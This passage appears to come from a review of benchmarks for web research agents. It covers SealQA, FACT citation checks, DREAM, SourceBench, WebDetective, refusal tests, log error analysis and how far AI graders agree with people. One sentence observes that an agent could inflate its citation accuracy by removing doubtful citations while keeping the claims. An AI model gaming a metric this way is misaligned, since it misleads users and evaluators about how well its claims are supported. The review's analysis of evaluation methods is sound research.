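A careful agent would see the Turing Award in its first results and then search for a later joint prize. Once it found the 2025 prize, it would confirm that all three men had shared it. The misleading pages may all just be old. A 2020 profile that calls the Turing Award their latest joint prize was right when it came out. The agent has to compare dates, and it will fail if it goes with the majority of pages. Following the majority may be a common habit. *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026) cites another test, DeepHalluBench, in which agents favored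 evidence they saw early or repeatedly.

A wrong answer on SealQA doesn't prove that the agent trusted a bad page. OpenAI's o3 was asked how many times a US team had won the ICPC World Finals, a programming contest, after 1997. Its reasoning included MIT's 2022 win, but it answered "Zero". GPT-5 was asked which two countries share the longest continuous border. It didn't search, on the grounds that the fact was stable, and answered Canada and the United States. The reference answer is Kazakhstan and Russia.

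The reference answers also depend on a choice of sources. One question asks how many offices Google has opened in three regions since January 2022. Pham and colleagues subtracted the 23 offices on Wikipedia's list at that date from the 34 on its current list and got 11. If Google has also closed an office since then, it opened more than 11, and an agent that found the right number in better records would be marked wrong.

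### Accuracy with and without search

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five models. OpenAI's models used ChatGPT's built-in search. For the other two, a program pasted Google results into the prompt, a method called FreshPrompt.

| Model | SEAL-0, no search | SEAL-0, search | SEAL-HARD, no search | SEAL-HARD, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.0 | 20.5 |
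| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.0 | 0.0 | 13.8 | 11.8 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 15.3 | 43.2 | 37.8 | 63.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.0 | 5.4 | 4.3 | 11.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.4 | 1.8 | 22.4 | 11.0 |

The two GPT-4.1 models score zero on SEAL-0 because of how the questions were selected, so their scores can't be fairly compared with those of models that weren't used in the selection.

Search greatly improved GPT-5's score on SEAL-HARD but halved DeepSeek-R1's, partly because the models got their search results in different ways. DeepSeek-R1 couldn't write its own queries or search further. GPT-4.1 gained 5.5 points with built-in search but lost 0.4 with FreshPrompt.

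DeepSeek-R1 is the clearest example in SealQA of a model misled by what it read. On questions whose answers never change, its accuracy fell from 32.9% without search to 15.2% with it, so the model evidently abandoned many correct answers after reading the search results. Search raised its accuracy from zero to 5.4% on questions about 2025, whose answers it couldn't have learned in training.

SealQA questions with unhelpful search results were slightly harder than those with conflicting results. With search, GPT-4.1 correctly answered 22.2% of the questions with conflicting results and 18.2% of those with unhelpful results. GPT-5 correctly answered 64.6% and 62.7%, respectively. Much of SealQA's difficulty therefore lies in finding a good page at all.

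Five researchers who had not written any questions tried 50 from SEAL-HARD, with up to 15 minutes for each. Using Google freely, they averaged 38.8%, and the best of them reached 64%. They then received five links per question, one with the right answer and four with conflicting or misleading information. This setup isolates the choice of source better than anything else in the paper, but their average rose only to 50.4%. On the same 50 questions, o3 scored 28%.

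### More reasoning and more distractors

Pham and colleagues report that more reasoning doesn't reliably improve accuracy. At low, medium and high reasoning effort, o3 scored 11.7%, 17.1% and 14.4% on SEAL-0, and the smaller o4-mini scored 6.3%, 5.4% and 4.5%. They suspect that long reasoning gives misleading material more chances to influence the answer.

These differences amount to only a few questions. o4-mini answered seven, six and five correctly, and o3 answered 13, 19 and 16. The results show that extra reasoning brings no large gain, but they are too few to show that it does harm. Repeated attempts made more difference. With five tries per question at medium effort, o4-mini was right at least once on 16.2% of the questions.

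LONGSEAL measures the effect of distractors directly. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the helpful document came first.

| Model | 12 distractors | 20 distractors | 30 distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 32.7 | 29.9 | 29.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.0 | 6.3 | 3.9 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 10.2 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

GPT-4.1-mini held up well as distractors were added, but the performance of the other two models fell sharply. The average prompt also grew from 27,600 tokens with 12 distractors to 70,100 with 30, so length alone could explain part of the drop. The position of the helpful document made little difference to GPT-4.1-mini's performance.

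Even when given only the helpful document, with every distractor removed, GPT-4.1 scored just 48.0% and o3-mini 56.7%. Some questions need counting or arithmetic after the agent has found the page. Others may need more than one page, like the Google question, which compares two versions of a list.

### SEAL-0 scores in 2026

LLM Stats' *Seal-0* page lists six models, led by Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 at 57.4% and Kimi K2-Thinking at 56.3%. Alibaba's much smaller Qwen3.5-27B scores 47.2%. AnotherWrapper, another site that lists scores, still ranked Kimi K2.5 first on August 20, 2026. These lists cover few models, so the best systems of late 2026 may score higher.

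Scores also depend on the test setup. Wizwand's *Complex Reasoning on Seal-0* page lists April 2026 results of 51.4% for GPT-5 at high reasoning, 8 points above GPT-5's score in the original paper, and 53.4% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The page also lists 41.8% for LiteResearcher-4B, a 4-billion-parameter research agent.

Some of the progress may have causes other than better judgment of sources. The questions are public, and Pham and colleagues say they can't stop an agent with web access from finding the dataset. In their conference slides, they add that Google's Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi have used the dataset. Developers who track their scores on a test can also end up tuning their models to it.

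### Checking citations one at a time

Citation checks work on any report because they need no reference answer. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains 100 research tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, collected from experienced specialists in 22 fields. Its citation check is FACT, short for "Factual Abundance and Citation Trustworthiness".

A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, first extracts every cited claim and pairs it with its source's URL. If several pairs give the same fact from the same page, the judge keeps one. A program then downloads the text of each page, and the judge decides whether the text supports the claim. In a check on 100 pairs, the judge matched 96% of the human "support" verdicts and 92% of the human "not support" verdicts.

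Suppose the report on task $t$ has $N_t$ distinct pairs, of which $S_t$ have support. Over $n$ tasks, the two scores are

$$\text{citation accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_t \frac{S_t}{N_t}, \qquad \text{supported citations} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_t S_t$$

A report without citations counts as zero in both. Du and colleagues collected these results in April and May 2025:

| System | Citation accuracy | Supported citations per report |
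|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 81.4% | 111.2 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 78.0% | 40.8 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 90.2% | 31.3 |
| Grok Deeper Search | 83.6% | 8.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 93.7% | 32.5 |

In *ResearchRubrics*, Sharma and colleagues repeat the contrast between Gemini and Perplexity, using figures from this table. The 111 and 31 are counts of supported citations only. Dividing them by each system's accuracy gives a total of roughly 137 citations per report for Gemini and 35 for Perplexity. About 25 citations in a Gemini report are therefore unsupported, compared with three or four in a Perplexity report.

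Du and colleagues conclude that Perplexity is better at recalling what it retrieved. Perplexity may also have cited sources for easier claims, since a date is easier to match to a page than a summary of a debate. FACT doesn't adjust for that. It also excludes claims without a citation, so an agent could raise its citation accuracy by removing the citations it was least sure of and keeping the claims.

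*Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tests 14 models on whether their links work, whether the linked pages are relevant, and whether the cited facts are accurate. The models scored lowest on accuracy, and their scores also varied most there. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tests the models that judge citations, using a report with deliberate factual errors, links to irrelevant pages, and links to plausible pages that don't support the claim.

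### Support, trustworthiness and truth

People often treat a good citation as a single property, but it combines at least three. The page may support the claim, the page may be trustworthy, and the claim may be true. The prize question shows how these come apart. The cited pages here are hypothetical:

| Answer | Cited page | Page supports the claim | Page is trustworthy | Claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
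| Queen Elizabeth Prize, 2025 | The prize's own announcement | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Queen Elizabeth Prize, 2025 | An anonymous forum post about the prize | Yes | No | Yes |
| Queen Elizabeth Prize, 2025 | The 2018 Turing Award announcement | No | Yes | Yes |
| Turing Award, 2018 | A newspaper profile from 2020 calling it their latest joint award | Yes | Yes | No |

SealQA would accept the first three answers because it grades only the answer, while FACT grades only whether the citations support it and would accept the first, second and fourth.

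In *DREAM*, Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues (2026) used 15 pairs of claims to show that FACT doesn't catch a false claim when the cited page supports it. Each pair had a true claim and a false one, each citing a page that supported it. One false claim, which cited the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), was that cracking your knuckles can wear away cartilage and raise the risk of arthritis. FACT's citation accuracy stayed near 100% as the team replaced more of the true claims with false ones.

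The team had picked pages that matched the false claims, so that result was built into the experiment. It shows that FACT can't detect a well-cited falsehood, but not how often real agents produce one. A few of the pairs are also less clear-cut than they look. The "true" claim about cryptocurrency is that illicit activity makes up less than 1% of transaction volume, and the "false" one is that about 46% of bitcoin transactions are illegal. The first measures value across all cryptocurrencies, while the second measures the number of bitcoin transactions.

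Accuracy and citation quality also diverged in real reports. Ben Avraham and colleagues scored three open research agents from 0 to 100 on the accuracy of their claims and on their citations. The citation score combines the share of claims that have a citation with the share of cited claims that the cited page supports. Smolagents Open Deep Research scored highest on accuracy (58.2) but only 4.8 on citations, because it rarely cited anything. LangChain's Open Deep Research scored highest on citations (15.9) and lowest on accuracy (44.6).

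### Checking whether a claim is true

To measure truth separately, DREAM ignores the report's citations and searches the web again. A model picks the 30 most important factual claims and writes neutral queries for each. For a claim that inflation fell to 2%, it would search for the current inflation rate, so that the wording doesn't favor pages that agree. It then collects passages for and against the claim and labels the claim supported, partly supported, contradicted or unverifiable. The score is

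$$F = \frac{N_{\text{supported}} + 0.5\,N_{\text{partly}}}{N_{\text{supported}} + N_{\text{partly}} + N_{\text{contradicted}}}$$

If 18 of the 30 claims are supported, 4 partly supported, 3 contradicted and 5 unverifiable, the score is 20/25, or 0.80. The score excludes unverifiable claims, so it doesn't penalize an agent for inventing a detail so obscure that no page mentions it.

In the experiment with the 15 pairs, this score fell steadily as the share of false claims rose. However, the method still requires choosing which web pages to believe, so if an old myth fills the search results, the judge has the same problem as the agent it is grading.

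A specific checklist makes outdated evidence easier to catch. Ben Avraham and colleagues had an agent write reports on 20 fast-moving topics, once with current sources, once with sources up to January 2025, and once with sources up to January 2024. The reports averaged 50.0, 50.0 and 44.8 on DeepResearch Bench's comprehensiveness score, and 79.4, 44.8 and 22.3 on a checklist that DREAM built from a fresh search. On the current leadership of the papacy, the report limited to sources up to January 2024 scored highest of the three on comprehensiveness but zero on the fresh checklist.

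The difference comes from how the items are worded. For a report on TikTok's legal position in the US, DeepResearch Bench's criteria require the report to give the deadline for a sale, so an outdated deadline can appear to satisfy them. DREAM's checklist requires the report to give the deadline as January 23, 2026.

### Grading the sources themselves

*SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) grades the cited pages instead of the answer. The researchers put 100 questions to 12 systems and collected 3,996 pages. A language model rates each page from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. Three concern its content: relevance, factual accuracy and neutrality. The other five are freshness, clear ownership, a named and qualified author, a reputable site and a readable layout. In the overall score, which is out of 100, each content rating counts one and a half times as much as each of the others. The table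 shows six of the systems.

| System | Relevance | Factual accuracy | Site reputation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.92 | 4.77 | 4.74 | 89.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.33 | 4.51 | 4.33 | 83.4 |
| Gensee search | 4.44 | 4.43 | 4.10 | 81.8 |
| Google search, top five results | 3.95 | 4.22 | 4.23 | 79.9 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 3.69 | 4.08 | 4.18 | 78.5 |
| Tavily search | 3.55 | 4.07 | 4.16 | 78.3 |

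GPT-5 scored well above the other 11 systems, which all scored between 78 and 84. However, its pages were slightly less relevant than Google's. One author works at GenseeAI, which makes the search tool that ranked third.

A system's score depends partly on its search tool. When Jin and colleagues switched DeepSeek's chat model from Tavily to Gensee, its overall score rose from 70.1 to 76.0. DeepSeek's reasoning model scored slightly higher with Tavily (75.8) than with Gensee (74.1). A high score can therefore mean that the model chose well or that the search tool returned little bad material.

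The model's ratings are approximate. Two graduate students graded 45 pages by hand, and the model's ratings differed from theirs by 0.37 to 0.91 points on average, depending on the quality being rated, with the largest difference for freshness. The team also used those 45 pages to choose the examples in the model's instructions, so its errors on new pages may be larger.

Any such grading relies on an assumption about authority. *AuthorityBench* (2026) states its assumption explicitly, defining source authority as a property of the publisher, independent of what any single document contains. SourceBench makes a similar assumption when it rates factual accuracy, giving the top mark to pages that cite primary sources such as government, university or scientific ones. This rewards the kind of page that is usually accurate without checking whether the particular page is.

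DREAM's own reputation score rates whole sites from 1 to 10. Government agencies and leading universities get 9 or 10, established news organisations 7 or 8, and social media and unverified blogs 1 to 3. The source for the knuckle-cracking claim is on NIH's site, so it would score 9 or 10. But that site also hosts an archive of papers by outside researchers, so its score is weak evidence of any one paper's reliability.

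DREAM's average counts each site once per report, however often the report cites it. A report that cites nine sites rated 9 and a blog rated 2 scores 0.83, even if most of its claims come from the blog.

Using a single scale also means assuming that the same publishers are reliable on every subject. A company's site may be the best source on when its product was released but a poor one on whether the product is safe. On the prize question, a site rating would rank a newspaper's 2020 profile of LeCun above a 2025 social media post in which Hinton announced the new prize, even though only the post would have the right answer.

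## WebDetective and search logs: finding where a search failed

Citation checks and source ratings apply only to what an agent wrote, so they can't explain why a fact is missing. To find out, researchers can control the path to the evidence, so that they know which pages the agent needed, or let the agent search normally and label the mistakes in its log. *Demystifying Deep Search* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes the controlled approach with WebDetective, a set of 200 questions about Wikipedia.

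### Questions without hints

Many test questions reveal part of the route to the answer. "Who is the husband of the stepmother of the brother of Kane Cornes?" lists the steps in order. A BrowseComp-style question would instead describe the target as a former footballer who presents on the radio station 5AA and is at least 20 years older than his wife, and the agent could check candidates against that description. The WebDetective question is only "Who is the father of Kane Cornes?", so the agent has to work out which connections matter.

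This would be easy with ordinary web access, so agents work in an altered copy of Wikipedia. For each question, Song and colleagues removed the direct link between the starting page and the answer, and a program found the shortest remaining route. In this example, the route runs from Kane to his brother Chad, to Chad's stepmother Nicole, and to Nicole's husband Graham. The copy hides each name on the route until the agent opens the page before it.

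Most routes between two Wikipedia pages have nothing to do with the question. The filter kept a route only if Alibaba's Qwen3-235B failed the question without evidence, answered it correctly when given one sentence from each step, and failed again when any of those sentences was missing. Two researchers reviewed about 450 of the remaining questions and kept 200, most of which need two or three steps.

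Even a route that passed these checks may not prove the answer. Graham is Kane's father only if the brothers have the same father, which the three facts don't establish. If a careful agent declined to answer for that reason, WebDetective would classify this as a refusal despite sufficient evidence.

### A score for each stage

For each fact $i$ on the route, $k_i$ is 1 if the agent opened the page with that fact, or if the model can supply the fact from memory when asked for it separately. Otherwise it is 0. The agent has enough evidence if

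$$KS = \prod_i k_i = 1$$

so a single missing fact is enough to fail. Song and colleagues also accept other routes if a judge can answer the question from the pages the agent opened. The knowledge score is the share of questions with enough evidence. A separate search score adds the questions that an agent answered correctly without meeting this standard, provided that it searched and took no more steps than the reference route.

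Let $S$ be the questions with enough evidence and $I$ the rest. Let $R$ be the questions the agent refused, $A$ those it attempted, and $A_c$ those it answered correctly. Refusal and use of evidence each get an F1 score:

$$F_{\text{refusal}} = \frac{2\,|R \cap I|}{|R| + |I|}, \qquad F_{\text{use}} = \frac{2\,|A_c \cap S|}{|A| + |S|}$$

For refusal, recall is $|R \cap I|/|I|$ and precision is $|R \cap I|/|R|$. For use of evidence, they are $|A_c \cap S|/|S|$ and $|A_c \cap S|/|A|$. The generation score combines the two:

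$$G = \frac{F_{\text{refusal}} + F_{\text{use}}}{2} \times \frac{|S|}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of questions. The last factor stops an agent from scoring well by barely searching and refusing everything. But an agent that always found enough evidence would have nothing to refuse correctly, so the formula doesn't suit a perfect searcher.

Two more measures separate the failures that happen despite enough evidence. The model answers again with only the relevant sentences from the pages it opened. If it still fails, Song and colleagues call this forgetting, because the model doesn't apply facts that it could state when asked separately. If it now succeeds, irrelevant material led it astray the first time. With $W$ as the failures in $S$, and $W_f$ and $W_s$ as those where the second attempt fails or succeeds,

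$$\text{forget rate} = \frac{|W_f|}{|W|}, \qquad \text{lead-astray rate} = \frac{|W_s|}{|W|}$$

By these definitions, the rates must add up to 100%, but the published rates for GPT-5, 17.7% and 32.9%, add up to 50.6%. They are consistent with using all the questions with enough evidence as the denominator.

### What 25 models got wrong

Each model could make up to 40 tool calls and had a context limit of 32,000 tokens. The models date from 2025. The table gives results for seven of them, in percent.

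| Model | Enough evidence | Use of evidence (F1) | Refusal (F1) | Generation score | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-Pro | 71.0 | 49.4 | 9.4 | 20.9 | 56.0 |
| GPT-5 | 79.0 | 49.6 | 8.9 | 23.2 | 50.5 |
| Grok-4 | 74.0 | 56.2 | 37.6 | 34.7 | 50.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.0 | 48.5 | 28.6 | 28.5 | 44.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.5 | 24.7 | 10.9 | 11.6 | 28.5 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 72.5 | 24.2 | 6.6 | 11.2 | 21.5 |
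| Doubao-1.6-Flash | 54.5 | 19.5 | 54.0 | 20.0 | 13.5 |

The F1 scores are easier to interpret as counts. GPT-5's published percentages imply these:

| GPT-5's response | Enough evidence | Not enough evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 88 | 13 |
| Wrong | 69 | 27 |
| Refused | 1 | 2 |

GPT-5 had enough evidence to answer 158 questions but got only 88 right, and these failures were its largest source of error. Qwen3-235B did much worse, answering about 41 of 145 correctly. When Song and colleagues built the test, a model from the same family answered every question correctly from the clean sentences, so the difficulty must lie largely in retaining and combining facts during a long search.

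On average, forgetting was about 10 points more common than being led astray, but the reverse was true for GPT-5, o3-Pro, Grok-4 and Claude Opus 4.1. Better models evidently recall separate facts well but still lose the answer among irrelevant pages.

GPT-5 also gave 13 correct answers without enough evidence. It may have known them directly, because the screening removed only answers that Qwen3-235B knew. 

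Song and colleagues describe appropriate refusal as nearly absent, which fits OpenAI's best models. GPT-5 refused 2 of the 42 questions for which it lacked evidence, and o3 refused 1 of 60. Grok-4 did better, refusing about 19 of 52. ByteDance's Doubao-1.6-Flash had the highest refusal F1, at 54%, but it refused about 124 of the 200 questions, including 66 for which it had enough evidence. Refusing all 200 would have raised its F1 to 63%.

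The paper also suggests that current models face a trade-off between using evidence well and refusing well. Grok-4 is a counterexample, since it had the best score for using evidence and the fourth best for refusal.

### EvidenceLoop

Song and colleagues built a workflow called EvidenceLoop to address these failures. Three agents search in parallel for up to three rounds. After each round, other models extract the useful findings and merge them into a summary for the next. Every page gets an ID, so an agent can work from the summary and reopen the original page when needed. Before finishing, an agent must split its answer into claims and link each one to an ID. A verifier checks that the pages support the claims and that the claims answer the question. If either check fails, it returns specific feedback.

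| Base model | Correct, alone | Correct, EvidenceLoop | Use of evidence, alone | Use of evidence, EvidenceLoop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.0% | 25.0% | 15.6% | 23.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 20.5% | 28.5% | 16.4% | 25.0% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 19.0% | 23.5% | 18.0% | 19.7% |

A 5-point gain is ten questions and could be chance, but three gains in the same direction are more convincing. EvidenceLoop didn't improve refusal, even though the workflow is supposed to refuse when verification fails. With DeepSeek-R1, refusal F1 fell from 18.8% to 18.0%.

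The cause of the gains is uncertain. Removing the page memory from the DeepSeek-R1-0528 version lowered its search score from 71.5% to 63.0%, but its use of evidence fell only from 25.0% to 24.4%. Without the verifier, use of evidence was 23.5%, still far above the 16.4% the model scored alone. As with MARCA's subagents, much of the improvement may come simply from extra searching.

### Refusing when there is no evidence to find

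Every WebDetective question has an answer that the agent could find, so the best response to missing evidence is often to keep searching. Refusing to answer matters more for questions where the evidence doesn't exist.

In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) created such cases by deleting the supporting passages from a Wikipedia index. They used 257 questions from one older test and 300 from another. Claude Opus 5.5 declined to answer 0.4% of the first set and 2.0% of the second. It answered about 41% of each set correctly from memory and got about half wrong, though the automatic grading somewhat overstates the errors.

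Refusing everything would therefore have lost many correct answers, which may be acceptable only to users who need a source. Telling the model to answer "unknown" when it lacked supporting evidence didn't help it tell correct answers from wrong ones. On the first set, refusals rose to 21.4%, correct answers fell from 41.6% to 22.2%, and wrong answers fell only from 52.9% to 50.6%.

Search tools make refusal harder because they return their closest matches even when nothing relevant exists. When Chandradevan and colleagues replaced those matches with a message that the search had found nothing reliable, the average refusal rate of two smaller Qwen3 models rose from 23% to 97%. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate rose from 28% to 57%. The message raised the rates of Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 by only about 2 points. In this experiment, the tool always identified missing evidence correctly. A real search tool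 would have to estimate whether evidence was missing, and would sometimes report a failure when the answer was there.

*HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 889 questions that have no proper answer because they contain a false premise, ask for something unknown or leave out necessary context. The best model, Qwen3.5-397B, declined for the right reason on 42.9% of them. Nine of the ten models did worse with search than without it. GPT-5.4, for example, fell from 28.5% to 25.2%. Search led the models to abandon 20% to 67% of the correct refusals they had made without it. This may be because each successful step makes the question look answerable.

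All ten models did worst on questions with missing context, correctly declining to answer 1% to 12% of them. However, Xie and colleagues turned off the models' thinking modes, and about one in ten of the questions they rechecked by hand failed the review. The models might do better with thinking turned on and cleaner questions.

### System errors in the logs

Logs can show what happened in an ordinary search, including failures that a controlled copy of Wikipedia removes. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, studied 403 search tasks from four tests and 100 report tasks from DeepResearch Bench. They distinguish system errors, in which a tool call goes wrong, from task errors, in which the tools work but the agent searches or reasons badly.

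System errors include malformed calls, calls to tools that don't exist, dead links, and pages that block automated visitors. They also include using the wrong tool, as when one agent entered a page's address as a search query instead of opening the page. The table shows how often system errors occurred with MiroThinker-30B, an open research model.

| Test | Steps | Steps with a system error | Correct answers |
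|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 4,666 | 25% | 17% |
| BrowseComp-ZH (Chinese) | 6,170 | 21% | 42% |
| GAIA, text only | 4,362 | 72% | 63% |
| XBench-DeepSearch (Chinese) | 4,376 | 37% | 73% |

Choosing the wrong tool accounted for 64% of the 7,242 errors, blocked pages for 16%, malformed calls and invented tool names for 11%, and dead links for less than 1%. An agent can usually recover from such errors by trying again. On GAIA, nearly three quarters of the steps had an error of this kind, yet most answers were correct. BrowseComp had relatively few system errors but the lowest accuracy, so its difficulty must come from something else.

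### Task errors in searches and reports

For search tasks, Yu and colleagues define five task errors. The counts below cover all four tests.

| Search failure | What the agent does | MiroThinker-30B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring evidence | Retrieves a useful fact but doesn't use it | 50 | 6 |
| Relying on snippets | Reads search previews without opening the pages | 34 | 38 |
| Stopping early | Answers before it has all the evidence | 18 | 174 |
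| Following unproductive paths | Keeps exploring pages of little relevance | 26 | 5 |
| Poor queries | Writes vague queries or repeats ones that failed | 79 | 67 |
| No failure | | 198 | 113 |

(MiroThinker's published counts add up to 405, two more than the number of tasks.)

GPT-5-mini mostly stopped searching too soon, while MiroThinker kept searching but often looked for the wrong things or overlooked what it found. A larger search budget would probably help GPT-5-mini more than MiroThinker.

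The pattern also depends on the test. Poor queries affected 47 of MiroThinker's 100 BrowseComp runs but only 3 of its 103 GAIA runs. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) similarly reports that failure to find a good search direction explained about 78% of failed runs on BrowseComp and 6% on GAIA.

Yu and colleagues define three kinds of failure in reports. Neglecting contradictions means relying on one source without resolving its conflict with another. Unsupported synthesis means filling gaps with claims that the retrieved pages don't support. Drifting means losing track of the user's request or its constraints. Each system wrote 100 reports, and a report could have more than one failure.

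| Report failure | Open Deep Research with GPT-5 | Step-DeepResearch with Step-3.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected contradictions | 10 | 23 |
| Unsupported synthesis | 25 | 80 |
| Drifting from the task | 51 | 7 |
| None | 44 | 13 |

One report examined whether an airport with 500,000 passengers a year can measurably affect its region. It put the direct spending linked to one airport at $153 million, although a search result had given $295 million, and didn't explain the difference. It also quoted precise job figures from studies that the agent had failed to open. The two systems use different models and workflows, so the counts don't show which difference causes the failures.

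### One missing item, two diagnoses

Suppose a checklist for a report on the band Belle and Sebastian requires the compilation album that contains the song "Loneliness of a Middle Distance Runner", and the report leaves it out. WebDetective includes a question asking for the same album. The route to the answer starts at the novel that inspired the song's title, continues to the single *Jonathan David*, which had the song as a B-side, and ends at the album *Push Barman to Open Old Wounds*.

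The table gives five possible explanations. Except in the fourth row, assume that the model doesn't know the facts from memory.

| What happened | WebDetective's diagnosis | Log label |
|---|---|---|
| The agent repeated one failed query and opened neither page | Not enough evidence | Poor queries |
| It saw the single in a snippet but didn't open its page | Not enough evidence | Relying on snippets |
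| It opened both pages but left the album out | Enough evidence, not used | Ignoring evidence |
| It quit after one search, though the model can state both facts when asked | Enough evidence, not used | Stopping early |
| The single's page blocked the agent | Does not arise | System error |

The checklist gives zero in every case. The log labels are more useful for fixing the search because they distinguish a bad query from an unopened page. WebDetective also tests whether the model already knew the missing facts, which the log can't show. In the third row, WebDetective's second attempt with clean evidence would also show whether other pages had distracted the model.

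WebDetective also gives an agent credit for admitting that it doesn't know the answer. If the agent in the first row had replied that it couldn't identify the album, WebDetective would have counted this as an appropriate refusal, but the checklist item would still be unmet.

### Can a model label another model's mistakes?

Yu and colleagues used GPT-5 to assign the labels. People developed the categories by reading a sample of logs, but the paper reports no comparison between GPT-5's labels and human ones. The printed instructions for search tasks also omit two of the five failures (ignoring evidence and relying on snippets), so they can't be the exact instructions used to produce the published counts.

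As support for their labels, Yu and colleagues point out that the share of runs labeled as having no failures is close to the share with correct answers. For MiroThinker on BrowseComp, both are 17%. But GPT-5, which labeled the runs, had the reference answer, so it could label a run by checking the answer instead of the search. Knowing the answer can also make a reasonable query look poor.

GPT-5-mini's results on XBench-DeepSearch show that the labels don't simply reflect whether the answers were correct, but they raise a different doubt. GPT-5 labelled 75 of the 100 runs as stopping early, yet 41 of the 100 answers were correct. Even if the other 25 runs all ended in correct answers, at least 16 of the runs labelled as stopping early did too. In those runs, the agent may have guessed, or it may have stopped because it had enough information.

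Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, had experts review 2,790 logs and found errors in 97.3% of the failed runs and 36.9% of the successful ones. An error in the log therefore doesn't always explain the result. The experts marked errors in 2.9% of the segments where agents retrieved information, and in 60.5% of the segments where agents chose between candidates or settled on an answer. Four language models, given no extra tools or special procedure, found the first error in a log in only 10% to 16% of cases.

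*SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested methods for finding the decisive mistake in 1,243 failed runs. The best method, which used GPT-5.5, matched the human label for the cause in 54.8% of cases and for the exact step in 44.9%. Only one person labelled each run, so nobody knows how often two people would have agreed.

The categories are also open to dispute. Liang and colleagues treat poor queries and early stopping as symptoms, and look for the decision that caused them. They attribute 22.8% of failures to never looking for the key evidence and 27.2% to handling candidate answers badly, such as settling on one that fitted only some of the clues. In a quarter of failures, the correct answer was already in the retrieved text. But they had discarded runs in which the cause of failure was unclear from the logs, including some in which the search tool returned nothing, so these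 figures may understate retrieval problems.

Imperfect labels can still be useful. Liang and colleagues resumed Kimi K2.6's failed runs on another test from the step their method had identified, with advice on what to change. This corrected 17.4% of the runs, compared with 9.4% for a fresh attempt and 5.6% for a general reminder to think carefully, given at the same step. The specific diagnosis evidently helped more than an extra attempt alone.

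### Controlled pages and the live web

WebDetective avoids much of this uncertainty because its makers know where the evidence is, but its pages are unlike the ones people use. A real page about Kane Cornes is likely to name his father, and a real search may turn up conflicting accounts, outdated pages or a CAPTCHA. An agent that is poor at following hidden family links could still be good at ordinary research, and success in a clean copy of Wikipedia doesn't show that an agent would reject a bad source elsewhere.

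Live searches include these problems, but make it harder to judge whether an agent should have kept searching, because nobody can list every page that might have held the answer. For example, a log can show that the agent stopped after five searches, but not whether a sixth would have found anything.

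## How far the AI grader and the checklist can be trusted

A checklist score can be wrong because the judge marked an item wrongly or because the item asked for the wrong thing. On the Golden Globes checklist, a judge might overlook Adrien Brody's name in a long report. If the checklist named the wrong actor, even a perfect judge would fail every correct report on that item. Comparing the judge with human graders reveals only the judge's mistakes, because the humans use the same checklist.

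### Judges compared with people

For ResearchRubrics, Sharma and colleagues had nine experts grade all 303 reports and compared their verdicts with those of three models. For DRBench Pro, Huang and colleagues collected human verdicts on 3,695 items from 12 reports. The table gives each judge's macro-F1 against the human verdicts. The ResearchRubrics ranges cover the three products tested.

| Test | Judge | Met or not met | With "partly met" |
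|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchRubrics | GPT-5 | 0.72–0.73 | 0.54–0.55 |
| ResearchRubrics | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72–0.74 | 0.53 |
| ResearchRubrics | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.72–0.76 | 0.56–0.57 |
| DRBench Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| DRBench Pro | Qwen 3.8 Max | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| DRBench Pro | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.87 | 0.63 |

A judge with a macro-F1 of 0.74 can still make many errors. For example, if humans mark 60% of the items as met, a judge that mislabels a quarter of the met items and a quarter of the unmet ones would score 0.74.

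The grader's 13-point advantage on DRBench Pro probably comes from the checklist items. It can't come from a better model, because Gemini 2.5 Pro graded both tests. Each DRBench Pro item states a relationship documented on Wikipedia, which a report either covers or doesn't. Many ResearchRubrics items concern unstated expectations or how well a report connects its sources, which people can reasonably disagree about.

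The human verdicts may also be more consistent on DRBench Pro. Two annotators marked each item without seeing each other's verdicts or the judge's, and a third settled their disagreements.

### Is partial credit less reliable?

Every judge in the table agreed less with humans when "partly met" was a separate verdict. Some of the drop comes from adding a third option, because with equally common verdicts, random guessing gets a macro-F1 of about 0.50 with two options but only 0.33 with three.

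The comparison's design also favors two verdicts over three. Both teams asked the judge for three verdicts and then counted "partly met" as "not met". This can turn a disagreement into an agreement, such as when the judge said "partly met" and the human said "not met", but never the reverse. Neither experiment therefore shows whether a judge that could only answer yes or no would have done better.

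Some judges handled the third verdict, "partly met", much worse than others. DeepSeek V4 Pro separated fully met items from the rest almost as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its macro-F1 fell by 23 points when "partly met" counted separately, compared with 9 for Gemini. DeepSeek must often have disagreed with the humans about whether an item was partly met or not met. Those disagreements affect the scores of any test that gives half marks for "partly met".

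Huang and colleagues chose two verdicts for their final scores. The drawback is that a report that only partly covers every item scores the same as one that covers nothing.

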